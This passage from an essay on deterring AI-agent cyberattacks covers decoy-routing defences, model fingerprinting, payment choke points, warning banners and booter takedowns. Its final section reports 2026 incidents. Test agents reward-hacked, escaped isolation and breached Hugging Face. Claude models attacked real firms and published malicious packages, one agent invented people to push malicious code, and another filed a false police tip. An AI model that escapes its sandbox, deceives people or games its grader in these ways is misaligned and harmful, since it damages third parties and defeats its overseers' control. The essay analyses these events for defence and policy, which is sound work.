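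The last row matters more for defenders. Traps drew some of the humans' attention away from the real weaknesses, but the models attacked both the traps and the weaknesses. A decoy therefore won't protect the real target from an agent, though it can reveal that the agent is there. Prinos and colleagues work for Horizon3.ai, a security company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

Attackers can also teach their agents to spot decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a fingerprinting study, cites an AI hacking tool that correctly identified 97 per cent of open-source honeypots when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19 per cent without the list. Defenders who use publicly available decoys should expect attackers to use such lists. Pasquini and colleagues call deception a depreciating asset because each technique loses value once attackers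 know about it.

A decoy has some effect even when agents avoid it. Agents that skip every suspicious-looking server will skip some real ones too, and an owner could deliberately make a real server resemble a decoy. That would protect the server much as a fake alarm box protects a house by scaring burglars.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

If a decoy can't draw an agent away, a defender can move the agent without its knowledge. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that does this. Before any attack, an AI model reads a website's code, predicts which weak points attackers will target, and plans fake pages and fake passwords. When a visitor uses a fake password, opens a fake page or attacks one of the predicted weak points, a router marks that visitor as an attacker. It then sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the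 site, which holds a fake secret.

They tested the defence against two attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, on websites with known flaws. ARTEX is a free program that organises several agents into an attack, and in this test it ran on a DeepSeek model. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August.

| Attacker | Test sites | Real site broken into, no defence | Real site broken into, with decoys and copy |
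|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used in designing the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX found a working attack, but it worked on the copy. The defence therefore relied little on the agent's judgement. An agent that feels no fear and never gives up does no harm to the real site if it attacks only the copy. By contrast, Roh and colleagues cite another system, AgentTrap, which placed decoys beside the real weak point and left both within reach. It cut the share of successful attacks only from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent.

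A result of zero does not rule out failures. ARTEX broke into 30 undefended sites that also had a valid defended run, and the true failure rate for those sites could be as high as 11.6 per cent. Each attacker also tried each site only once per set-up. The main danger is that an attack reaches the real site before the router recognises the attacker, which would happen if the agent's first serious request found a flaw that the plan had missed.

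The test also made attackers easier to recognize than they would be on the open internet. Each attacker had a private entrance to the site, so the router could link all of its requests to the same source. On a public site, the router would have to rely on something like the visitor's address or login session, and an attacker who changed either would look like a new visitor. The crawler that Symbiote reported had more than 500,000 addresses available.

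Planning cost a median of only $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes per website. Roh and colleagues also tried a more elaborate version in which an AI model invented new bait during the attack. It cost nearly $2 more per attack and did not do significantly better.

Decoys can also give the operator false information. ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 defended tasks, and in 20 of those it had found no working attack. In five reports it labelled one item a decoy and presented another planted secret as real. Operators already had to check their agents' findings for made-up results, and planted secrets give them more to check. This adds to the one kind of labour that agents haven't yet taken over, which raises a, the cost of an attempt.

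### Finding out what is attacking

Detection can deter the operator if it leads back to them. Pasquini and colleagues built decoys designed to identify the attacker's model and its harness, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions.

One decoy is a fake service that offers passwords, but only to callers who state which model they are and write a short text, such as a note on how to undo a change. The text helps identify the model because models differ in wording and in the details they include. Another decoy identifies the harness by its behavior. For example, it waits 150 seconds before answering a request and records when the caller times out, since each harness has its own time limit.

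The method identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 per cent of attacks on two of the decoys, and the right harness out of four in 92 per cent. But its accuracy on models depends heavily on agents telling the truth about which model they are. From the text alone, it identified the right model only about half the time, compared with the 7 per cent expected by chance.

Pasquini and colleagues then told agents built on six of the models to give a false name. The agents did so in 92 per cent of runs, and the accuracy of the combined method fell to 8 per cent because it accepts any plausible name. The accuracy of judging by the text alone fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. Defenders who expect lies should therefore ignore the stated name, though these tests involved fewer models and a single type of task, so they may overstate the accuracy of judging by the text alone.

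Knowing which model an attacker used doesn't identify the attacker. If a provider runs the model, its records may show which account sent the commands, but for an open-weight model there may be no such records. Stolen keys can also mislead investigators, because the provider's records then point to the key's owner. The activist used a tool that switched between stolen keys, so the activist's traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

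### The banks behind spam

Email spam is a useful precedent for deterring attackers by reducing their rewards. Criminals automated it long before they had AI agents. Networks of hijacked computers sent the messages, so neither fear nor tiredness limited the volume.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of this business that was hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They also placed more than 100 orders to see which companies supplied the web address, the server, the product and the payment service.

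Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods that the spam advertised. A single Russian company registered almost 40 per cent of the web addresses, but the banks were harder to replace. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and a thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. A new bank account for a risky business took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would accept such customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months, and only one new bank appeared.

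One proposal was for American banks to refuse to pay the few banks that served spammers. Investigators could identify a new bank with a handful of test purchases, faster than the sellers could find another. This gave defenders a rare advantage, since attackers normally move faster.

Visa and MasterCard tightened their rules soon afterwards, and companies whose brands the sellers were copying began filing complaints based on test purchases. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales networks for two years. An account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then checked how the seller handled the next order.

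| Next order after an account stopped working | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further payment succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but with or without complaints, about the same share of sellers could no longer take payments. Changing banks was still expensive. Banks typically held back 10 per cent of a risky seller's income for three to six months to cover refunds. A seller who lost an account probably lost that money too, in many cases more than $1 million.

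The effect was much stronger on pirated software, where 6 of 16 accounts with complaints had no successful payment afterwards, compared with 8 of 44 accounts without complaints. These numbers are small, but sellers' messages support the finding. In late 2011 one network told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum user wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM is the trade's name for pirated software), and reported a week later that every such network had closed.

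McCoy and colleagues attribute this campaign's success to its persistence. It went after all the software sellers and every new account they opened, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept these sellers. The campaign against medicine sellers was less complete, and more of them survived.

The survivors adapted in ways that usually cost them sales. Some asked customers for a scan of their driving licence to keep out investigators, and one advertiser estimated that only about 10 per cent of his orders were still going through. Others disguised medicine sales as groceries or cosmetics, which risked heavy fines. Two software sellers dropped the products of the company that had complained. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

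### What cheap attempts do to the reward lever

When attempts cost less, removing part of the reward is less effective as a deterrent. The target in the previous section has a 2 per cent chance of being breached per attempt. A human attacker who spends $100 of labour on each attempt needs a reward of more than $5,000 to make a profit. An agent that costs $2 per attempt needs more than $100, and one that costs $0.20 needs more than $10. If the reward is $500, the defender has to remove more than 80 per cent of it to make attacks unprofitable for the $2 agent, and more than 98 per cent for the $0.20 agent.

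The shortage of money mules limits a gang's total income, whatever an attempt costs. A gang with 50 mules who can each make two transfers can cash out only 100 thefts, whether its agents have broken into 200 bank accounts or 20,000.

Some criminals are trying to automate that step. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that used bots to get through puzzles and automated identity checks and open accounts on trading exchanges and online marketplaces. The group stored the verified accounts for later use. It also set up fake verification pages that passed everything a victim entered to the real service, so the victim completed a genuine identity check and the group took over the verified session.

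Identity checks are therefore a weaker choke point than the banks were in 2011. An exchange can still freeze an account when stolen money arrives, regardless of who passed the identity check, but as with interruption, someone has to act before the money moves on.

### Ransoms

Extortion avoids most of the controls that hurt the spammers. When sellers of pirated software lost their card payments, they tried switching to PayPal and Bitcoin. By all accounts they failed, presumably because customers could easily buy elsewhere. A company whose data an attacker has stolen has a much stronger reason to work out how to pay in cryptocurrency. The attacker still has to turn the cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and an exchange's checks can matter at that step.

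Payment bans try to remove the reward earlier, by stopping victims from paying. North Carolina and Florida passed laws in 2021 and 2022 that ban state and local public bodies from paying ransoms. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Supporters argue that attackers have less reason to attack a hospital if they know it can't pay. Opponents reply that a hospital without working backups may then be unable to treat patients, and that some victims will pay in secret.

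A partial ban on paying extortionists may leave attacks profitable when break-ins cost little. An extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 demanded at least $75,000 from each victim. If a break-in costs $50, as Fagerland estimated for the October 2026 campaign, the attacker breaks even when one victim in 1,500 pays that much. That campaign targeted online shops, which are probably easier to break into than a hospital. At $5,000 per break-in, one victim in 15 would have to pay, and a ban that most victims obeyed could make the attacks unprofitable.

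A partial ban on ransom payments may protect the organizations it covers by sending attackers elsewhere. This works only if attackers know who is covered and choose their targets accordingly. An agent that reads victims' financial records to set the ransom could also check whether the law lets them pay, but an agent that attacks every open server won't check until it is already inside.

Attackers can also still profit when a victim refuses to pay, if they can sell the data. One ShinyHunters affiliate ran an online shop for stolen payment card records. Another claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from the bug bounty programmes of two companies it had broken into and extorted.

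Attackers can use stolen AI keys to run their next attacks, without finding a buyer. The Russian-speaking group that opened exchange accounts also broke into an AI company and switched its attacks over to the keys it found there. Owners can make stolen keys less valuable by capping the spending on each key and cancelling stolen ones quickly.

### Attackers who don't want money

Payment controls do nothing against spies, saboteurs and harassers. The Russian-linked group exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied the parts. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a search engine for exposing private details.

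Owners can still reduce what such attackers gain. A political party that deletes old records has fewer to lose, and encrypted files are worthless to a thief without the key. Decoys can reduce the value of what remains. A spy who suspects that some of the stolen designs are fake has to check all of them, or engineers could waste effort copying a part that doesn't work.

The reward for a saboteur or harasser is the harm done to the victim. A company that can restore its systems within an hour therefore offers a saboteur less reward than one that stays offline for a month, provided the attacker hasn't reached the backups. Recovery is harder when private details are published, because nobody can make them private again.

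## Are the people who run agents deterred by arrests, takedowns and warnings?

Someone who uses an agent to carry out an attack can still go to prison for it. Barriers, alarms and payment controls can stop operators who never think about the police, but deterrence can only work on those who do. Most of the evidence on deterrence comes from studies of people who attacked computers before they had agents. Researchers have shown some of them warnings during break-ins, and have counted attacks before and after police action.

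### Warnings during a break-in

Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up decoy computers on an American university's network and waited for people to break in. Each decoy rejected passwords until the intruder had made a preset number of guesses, then let the intruder use it for 30 days. Some decoys, chosen at random, displayed a banner after each login. The banner prohibited unauthorised use, listed criminal penalties and warned that the university might give evidence to the police.

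Intruders broke into 86 decoy computers and made 1,058 visits in one experiment, and broke into 502 and made 3,768 visits in another. The warning banner shortened their visits by a statistically significant amount, but it did not make them leave at once or come back less often. It shortened repeat visits less on computers with a lot of bandwidth, perhaps because a fast connection makes a hijacked computer more useful.

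CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department database that also covers the HOPE trials, rated such banners "Ineffective" after reviewing three randomised trials, including the 2014 study. Another of the trials, *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015), used 660 decoys, about half with a short notice that the system recorded all activity. According to CrimeSolutions, the notice had no significant effect on whether intruders typed any commands on their first visit or on whether they returned. In the third trial, led by Alexander Testa, a banner did not significantly affect how likely intruders were to look through the files or change who could open them.

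The original researchers read some of these results more favourably. Wilson and colleagues found that the notice made commands less likely during longer first visits and during later visits. This effect appears only in part of the data, so it is weaker evidence, but it fits the 2014 finding that intruders cut back without stopping, which criminologists would call restrictive deterrence.

*System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) tested for another sign of caution in a trial on a Chinese university's network. The researchers expected threatened intruders to check the computer sooner, for example to see whether anyone else was logged in. In the 478 break-ins where the intruder typed something, such a check was among the first two commands in 66 per cent of cases without a warning banner and 70 per cent with a legal threat. Only one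 of 36 comparisons was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Howell and colleagues suggest that some intruders could not read the banners.

Hattie Jones had already analysed the same data in a 2014 dissertation and found that a moral appeal reduced the number of commands, while a legal threat and a vague threat increased it. This is a single result, but it gives reason to doubt that the most threatening banner works best.

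### When an agent reads the banner

Maimon told a university reporter that the intruders in the 2014 study were people "sitting in front of a computer" (Roberts, 2014, *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion*). The person who saw the warning banner was therefore the person who could go to prison. When an agent breaks in, the agent processes the banner, and the operator may see only a final report. The attacker who launched more than 1,200 attacks with one short instruction in October 2026 was unlikely to read what each site displayed at login.

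The banner might still affect the agent. If an operator claims that a client has authorised a security test, a page that forbids access contradicts that claim. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked less often when it saw signs that an attack was unauthorised, and Ozer and Nti's agents responded better to a clear rule than to the mention of an auditor. A plain statement that nobody has authorised any testing may therefore work better than a list of penalties. The operator can, however, tell the agent to ignore such statements, or switch to a model without safeguards.

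None of the banner trials used AI agents as intruders, so these expectations are untested. Researchers could repeat the 2014 experiment with agents and compare a legal threat, a plain prohibition and no banner. They would need to record how often the agent stopped and how often it told its operator about the warning.

NSI's *Restrictive Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2022) summarises a talk in which Maimon recommended displaying warnings, messaging intruders after they get in, and spreading gossip about the authorities' ability to arrest hackers. He thought stopping all hacking was unrealistic and aimed for fewer, shorter and narrower intrusions. When an agent does the hacking, messages inside the computer go to the agent, but gossip on a forum still reaches the operator.

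### Police action against attack-for-hire services

Like people who run agents, customers of booter services choose a target and leave the attack to machines. They pay perhaps $10 to $20 a month for somebody else's computers to knock the target offline. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured how police action affected the number of these attacks. They counted attacks worldwide each week using a network of decoy servers that attackers tried to bounce traffic off.

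They estimated how many attacks to expect from the long-term trend and the time of year, then looked for periods when the count fell well below that. They found five, each around the time of a widely reported event. The last column of the table gives the size of the fall multiplied by its length, which is the number of weeks without any attacks that would have had the same effect.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent weeks without attacks |
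|---|---|---|---|
| The hacking site HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentence in the case of the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentences for authors of the Mirai botnet, and other police action, autumn 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
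| The FBI seizes 15 booter web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The severity of the sentence does not explain which cases were followed by a fall in attacks. The vDOS defendant received a suspended sentence and Mirai's creators received probation and community service, yet attacks fell after both. A British court sent the operator of Titanium Stresser to a young offenders' institution for two years in April 2017, and no significant fall followed. Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. They rate broad action that makes booters hard to find above taking down a single service.

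Collier and colleagues looked for falls in attacks first and then matched them to events from a timeline of more than a dozen, so some matches could be coincidence. Differences between countries make that less likely. Dutch police led the Webstresser operation, and attacks on the Netherlands then rose by 146 per cent for four weeks while attacks on the United States and Germany fell. Collier and colleagues think the rise was a reprisal, which would mean that arrests can provoke offenders as well as deter them.

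Google adverts were the cheapest measure and may have worked best. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters, services that launch denial-of-service attacks for a fee, that such attacks were illegal. Growth in attacks on the UK averaged 3.2 points on the researchers' scale during 2017 and fell to about zero during the campaign. Growth in attacks on the United States, where the adverts did not appear, rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on the UK began to climb again after the campaign ended.

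Collier and colleagues think the adverts kept new customers out but had little effect on existing ones. They doubt that this was deterrence in the classical sense. Booter customers commonly told themselves that the attacks did little harm and were more or less legal, and the adverts undermined that belief. In the terms of situational crime prevention, the police had removed an excuse, which can work even on people who don't expect to be caught.

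### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

A much larger operation followed in December 2022. American authorities seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating at the time, and charged six people. The NCA arrested an 18-year-old and ran fake booter sites that showed visitors a legal warning after they registered. In May 2023 the authorities seized another 13 addresses. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the results using four sets of attack records and visits to the seized addresses, which now led to a police notice.

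| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Typical time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Fall in attacks worldwide | 20–40% | No significant fall |
| Duration | At most about six weeks | None |

The December result may overstate the effect of the police operation, because attacks often fall around Christmas. They fell significantly at Christmas 2021 in two of the four datasets, even without a takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the fall of 20 to 40 per cent as an upper limit on the operation's effect.

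The booters that came back attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits at their new addresses than at their old ones, yet the number of attacks recovered. Demand for attacks remained, and customers may have moved to new booters or found other ways to attack.

Some suppliers did give up, and 23 of the 48 booters seized in December never returned. One operator told customers that the income was risky and that more police action was coming, and others tried to sell their software or find freelance work. Nine of the 11 booters seized in May had already come back from the first seizure, and all nine came back again. They typically had a working site one hour after registering a new address. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns mainly drive out people who are weakly committed to the business, though a longer series might wear down the others.

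An agent could speed up the return further by doing the rebuilding, the dull work that made some booter staff quit. It would help less in winning back customers who had lost the address or feared a police trap. The fake sites were meant to create that fear, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the Cambridge researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper. The sites drew only about 7,000 visits in two months, but news of them spread on HackForums, where users warned each other to stay away.

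A message meant for a person can also go unnoticed when a program receives it. Some customers had connected their own software to a booter, and it kept sending requests to the seized addresses for months after the police took over. Software using one access key repeatedly requested three-hour attacks on the same few targets. Vu and colleagues think the key's owner was probably a reseller who had not noticed the takedown. An agent that understands text might have passed on the news, but its operator would still have had to ask or look.

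### More attacks, less risk for each

Even for operators who hear about arrests, the risk may hardly matter once it is spread over thousands of attacks. Suppose an operator considers capture as bad as losing $500,000. If the yearly chance of capture is 1 per cent however many attacks the operator launches, the expected punishment is equivalent to losing $5,000 a year. That is $250 per attack for someone who launches 20 attacks a year, but $2.50 for someone whose agents launch 2,000.

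The result is very different if each attack carries its own risk of leading the police to the operator. With a risk of 0.1 per cent per attack, the chance of capture after n attacks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 2 per cent for 20 attacks and 86 per cent for 2,000. The expected punishment per attack is S × (1 − 0.999ⁿ) / n, where S is the severity of the punishment if the operator is caught.

| Expected punishment per attack | 20 attacks a year | 2,000 attacks a year |
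|---|---|---|
| The yearly chance of capture stays at 1% | $250 | $2.50 |
| Each attack adds a 0.1% chance | $495 | $216 |

The figure in the bottom row falls only because the operator can be caught only once. The calculation assumes that the sentence doesn't grow with the number of victims, so the figure would fall less if judges punished large campaigns more heavily.

If an attack costs $5, one in ten succeeds and each success is worth $500, the operator earns $45 per attack on average before any punishment. The expected punishment per attack is larger than that in every case except the one with a fixed yearly risk and 2,000 attacks a year, where the operator gains $42.50 per attack, or $85,000 a year. With the same yearly risk but only 20 attacks, the operator would lose money.

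Real campaigns carry both kinds of risk. A friend who knows about the crime, or a server rented under a real name, creates roughly the same danger whether the operator attacks 20 targets or 2,000. A victim's logs, a ransom negotiation and a sale of stolen data each create a new chance of being traced, but these chances are not independent. If every attack passes through the same well-hidden servers, the thousandth may add almost no risk. One careless login, however, can tie the operator to every attack. The novice whose agents' logs contained his CV had left evidence of that kind.

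Several features of cybercrime keep the extra risk per attack low. Do and Selvadurai (2025), in *Future Crime*, list anonymity, reach across borders, scale and automation among those that make it harder to detect and investigate. But large campaigns attract more attention and let investigators compare evidence from many victims. In the example, doubling the sentence for the operator with a fixed risk adds only $2.50 to the expected cost of each attack, while evidence that gives each attack a 0.1 per cent chance of identifying the operator adds more than $200.

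### Recent sentences

American courts still impose long sentences on the hackers they can reach. The U.S. Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison* (2026) reports that a judge in California sentenced Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old from Dundee, to six years on 17 November 2026. He and others had sent fake text messages to companies' employees, defrauded at least a dozen companies and stolen more than $11.6 million in virtual currency from individuals. He was the last of five defendants to be sentenced.

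In September 2026 another court sentenced Cameron Wagenius, a 22-year-old former American soldier, to 70 months. He had broken into telecommunications companies and tried to extort more than $1 million in total. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026) adds that investigators identified and arrested him within weeks of his public threats in November 2024. A prosecutor said that he wanted status among criminal hackers. One of his threats also suggested that he wanted revenge for another hacker's arrest, so that arrest seems to have made him bolder.

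Punishment often comes slowly. Buchanan was sentenced more than three and a half years after his offences ended in April 2023, although he had been in US custody since April 2025. American prosecutors were able to reach him even though he lived in another country. These cases show that capture is possible but not how likely it is, because prosecutors' announcements leave out everyone who got away.

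Neither case concerned an attack run by agents. Published reports on the agent-run campaigns described earlier describe closed accounts, warnings to victims and reports to the authorities, but no trials. Given how long Buchanan's case took, the lack of trials for attacks in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence about whether the police will eventually find the operators. But an operator deciding today whether to attack has few examples to be afraid of. Prosecutors should find intent easiest to prove when the operator's instructions order the attack.

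### Operators beyond the reach of the law

Some operators have almost no chance of being caught. This is probably true of the espionage groups that Anthropic links to China and Russia, because a government that orders an attack has no reason to hand over the people who carry it out. If an operator launches 2,000 attacks a year and has a one in 100,000 yearly chance of capture, a punishment equivalent to losing $500,000 adds a quarter of a cent to the expected cost of each attack. Doubling the punishment raises that to half a cent.

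Criminals can have similar protection without working for a government. Collier and colleagues found no significant fall in attacks on targets in Russia after the Webstresser takedown, and they attribute this to Russia's approach to extradition. They assume that attackers and their targets tend to be in the same country. But they also estimate that attacks on Russian targets fell by a third for nine weeks after the FBI's seizures in December 2018. Someone who is safe from arrest can still lose a service located in a country where the police can act.

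Operators also learn to move out of reach. American companies had registered 43 of the 49 booter addresses seized in December 2022, but only 9 of the 13 seized in May 2023. The numbers are small, but the change fits restrictive deterrence.

### Newcomers and committed offenders

The booter studies suggest that, among operators the police can reach, newcomers and casual users are the easiest to deter. The adverts appear to have stopped new customers from starting, and the seizures drove out less committed operators. After the takedowns, HackForums users wrote more about the risk of arrest than they had five years earlier, and claimed much less often that booters were legal. Some of that change may be due to a different group of users, as the forum had turned towards fraud and small scams.

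Booter customers were also easy to frighten because they took few precautions. Only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies or similar services that hide a visitor's address, and none came through Tor, an anonymity network. At one service for disguising cryptocurrency payments, about 60 per cent of transactions came through such channels. A teenager who pays to disrupt a game has given little thought to the police and may stop after one warning, while someone who already hides every connection has accepted the risk and prepared for it.

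Researchers who study website defacement, in which hackers replace a site's content with their own, also argue for acting early. Dark Reading's *How Noob Website Hackers Can Become Persistent Threats* describes how Howell and Maimon followed newcomers for 52 weeks after the first defacement each newcomer publicly reported. If some newcomers become persistent attackers, an inexpensive warning in the first weeks could prevent more harm than a prison sentence years later.

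Agents also let novices attack, which may increase the number of people a warning could stop. But the police have to reach those novices before they instruct an agent. The British adverts worked because people had to search for a booter and saw the adverts on the search page. A beginner who asks an agent to find the tools and launch the attack may never see that page.

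## Who can be deterred when nobody ordered the attack?

The threat of prison can deter someone who orders an attack, but nobody ordered one in several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026. During tests by two AI companies, agents broke into other organisations' computers. In a government institute's tests, agents tried to plant malicious code in public software. The law can act only against the people who ran the tests, and they had not meant to attack anyone.

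### What the agents did

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test of hacking ability. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but they had found a way to message each other and reach the internet through a software repository. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that about 1,200 agents used the repository as a message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

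The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents had already found the hidden answer by cheating, but they believed the grader also checked how they had found it. The grader didn't check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September. In each, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package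 that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five.

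Agents also misbehaved in tests unrelated to hacking. On 18 July, while inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The Associated Press article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam.

### What each organisation concluded about the cause

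OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face break-in partly to reward hacking and partly to agents that rarely gave up on impossible tasks. It also blames its own safeguards. When it repeated the test with the instructions and controls that its customers' version has, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Had its monitors of the models' reasoning been running, they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how serious this was.

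Other investigators disagree about the agents' motives. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite Hugging Face's view that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. They also cite a finding by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that the agents most often joined out of curiosity about the scoring program.

In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had said they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause in its training. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the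 test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It names internet access as one cause, along with persistent agents, a very hard task, and no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Some prompts were also wrong, which led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But the wrong prompts can't be the whole explanation, because some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions.

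People chose whether to isolate the tests, run the monitors and pass on the warnings from May. The threat of punishment or a bill for damages could change such choices, even though nobody fully understands why the models behaved this way.

### Why computer crime law fits badly

American prosecutors charge hackers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act's computer-damage offences, as set out in the U.S. Code (2014), are defined by both what the person did and what the person intended.

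| What the person did | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|
| Knowingly sent a program, code or command that caused damage | Intentional |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage | Reckless, meaning that the person ignored a known risk |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage and loss | None required |

Recklessness is enough for the damage in the second row, but the access still has to be intentional. A company that carelessly leaves a test connected to the internet hasn't intentionally accessed anyone's computer. The agent may have, in some sense, but a court would have to attribute its intention to the company.

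*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report, shows how far lawyers disagree about whether AI companies are accountable for hacks their agents carry out on their own. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, thinks prosecutors could use existing statutes against a company that tests its agents recklessly. If an agent got loose and caused substantial damage, they would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, calls it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the hacks. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the companies to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked.

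Raj's view fits the text better. Nelson's tiger example is a good argument for making the owner pay, but compensation is mostly a matter for civil law. Zweiback may be right that another statute would cover a bad enough case, though he names none in the report.

FBI director Kash Patel told Congress the bureau should go after people who create models in order to commit crimes, not people who lawfully create something that a criminal then alters. By late September, the FBI had not announced an investigation of any of the incidents. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law. The probability of conviction, p, is therefore close to zero for a lawful company, so a longer sentence would add almost nothing to the expected punishment.

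That could change for future incidents. OpenAI called its models' behaviour unprecedented, but a company that runs the same kind of test today has read about what happened, so it would find it harder to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. This makes carelessness easier to prove, but it still doesn't make the attack intentional.

### Negligence and strict liability

Victims can sue even if prosecutors do nothing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some lawsuits, but it excludes claims for the negligent design of software, so a victim of an undirected attack would probably have to rely on ordinary civil law. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than it should have, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

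Suppose an AI laboratory plans a hacking test, and an agent that escapes from it would cause a hypothetical $10 million of harm to other people.

| Precautions | Cost to the laboratory | Chance of escape | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Isolating the test from the internet | $100,000 | 3% | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Isolation and live monitoring | $250,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $350,000 |
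| Isolation, monitoring and a person watching every run | $600,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $650,000 |

Isolation with monitoring has the lowest total cost. Under strict liability, the laboratory bears that whole cost, so it chooses this option to save money. If courts applying a negligence rule require both isolation and monitoring, a laboratory that complies spends $250,000 and owes nothing even if an agent escapes. A laboratory that only isolates the test spends $100,000 and expects to pay $300,000 in damages, so complying is cheaper and both rules lead to the same level of care.

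Negligence and strict liability differ in how many tests the laboratory runs. If a test is worth $300,000 to the laboratory, a negligence rule leaves a profit of $50,000, so the test goes ahead even though its full cost is $350,000. Under strict liability, the laboratory would bear that full cost and drop the test. The economist Steven Shavell explained this difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). It matters for AI because laboratories run so many tests. In its first search of 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into real systems.

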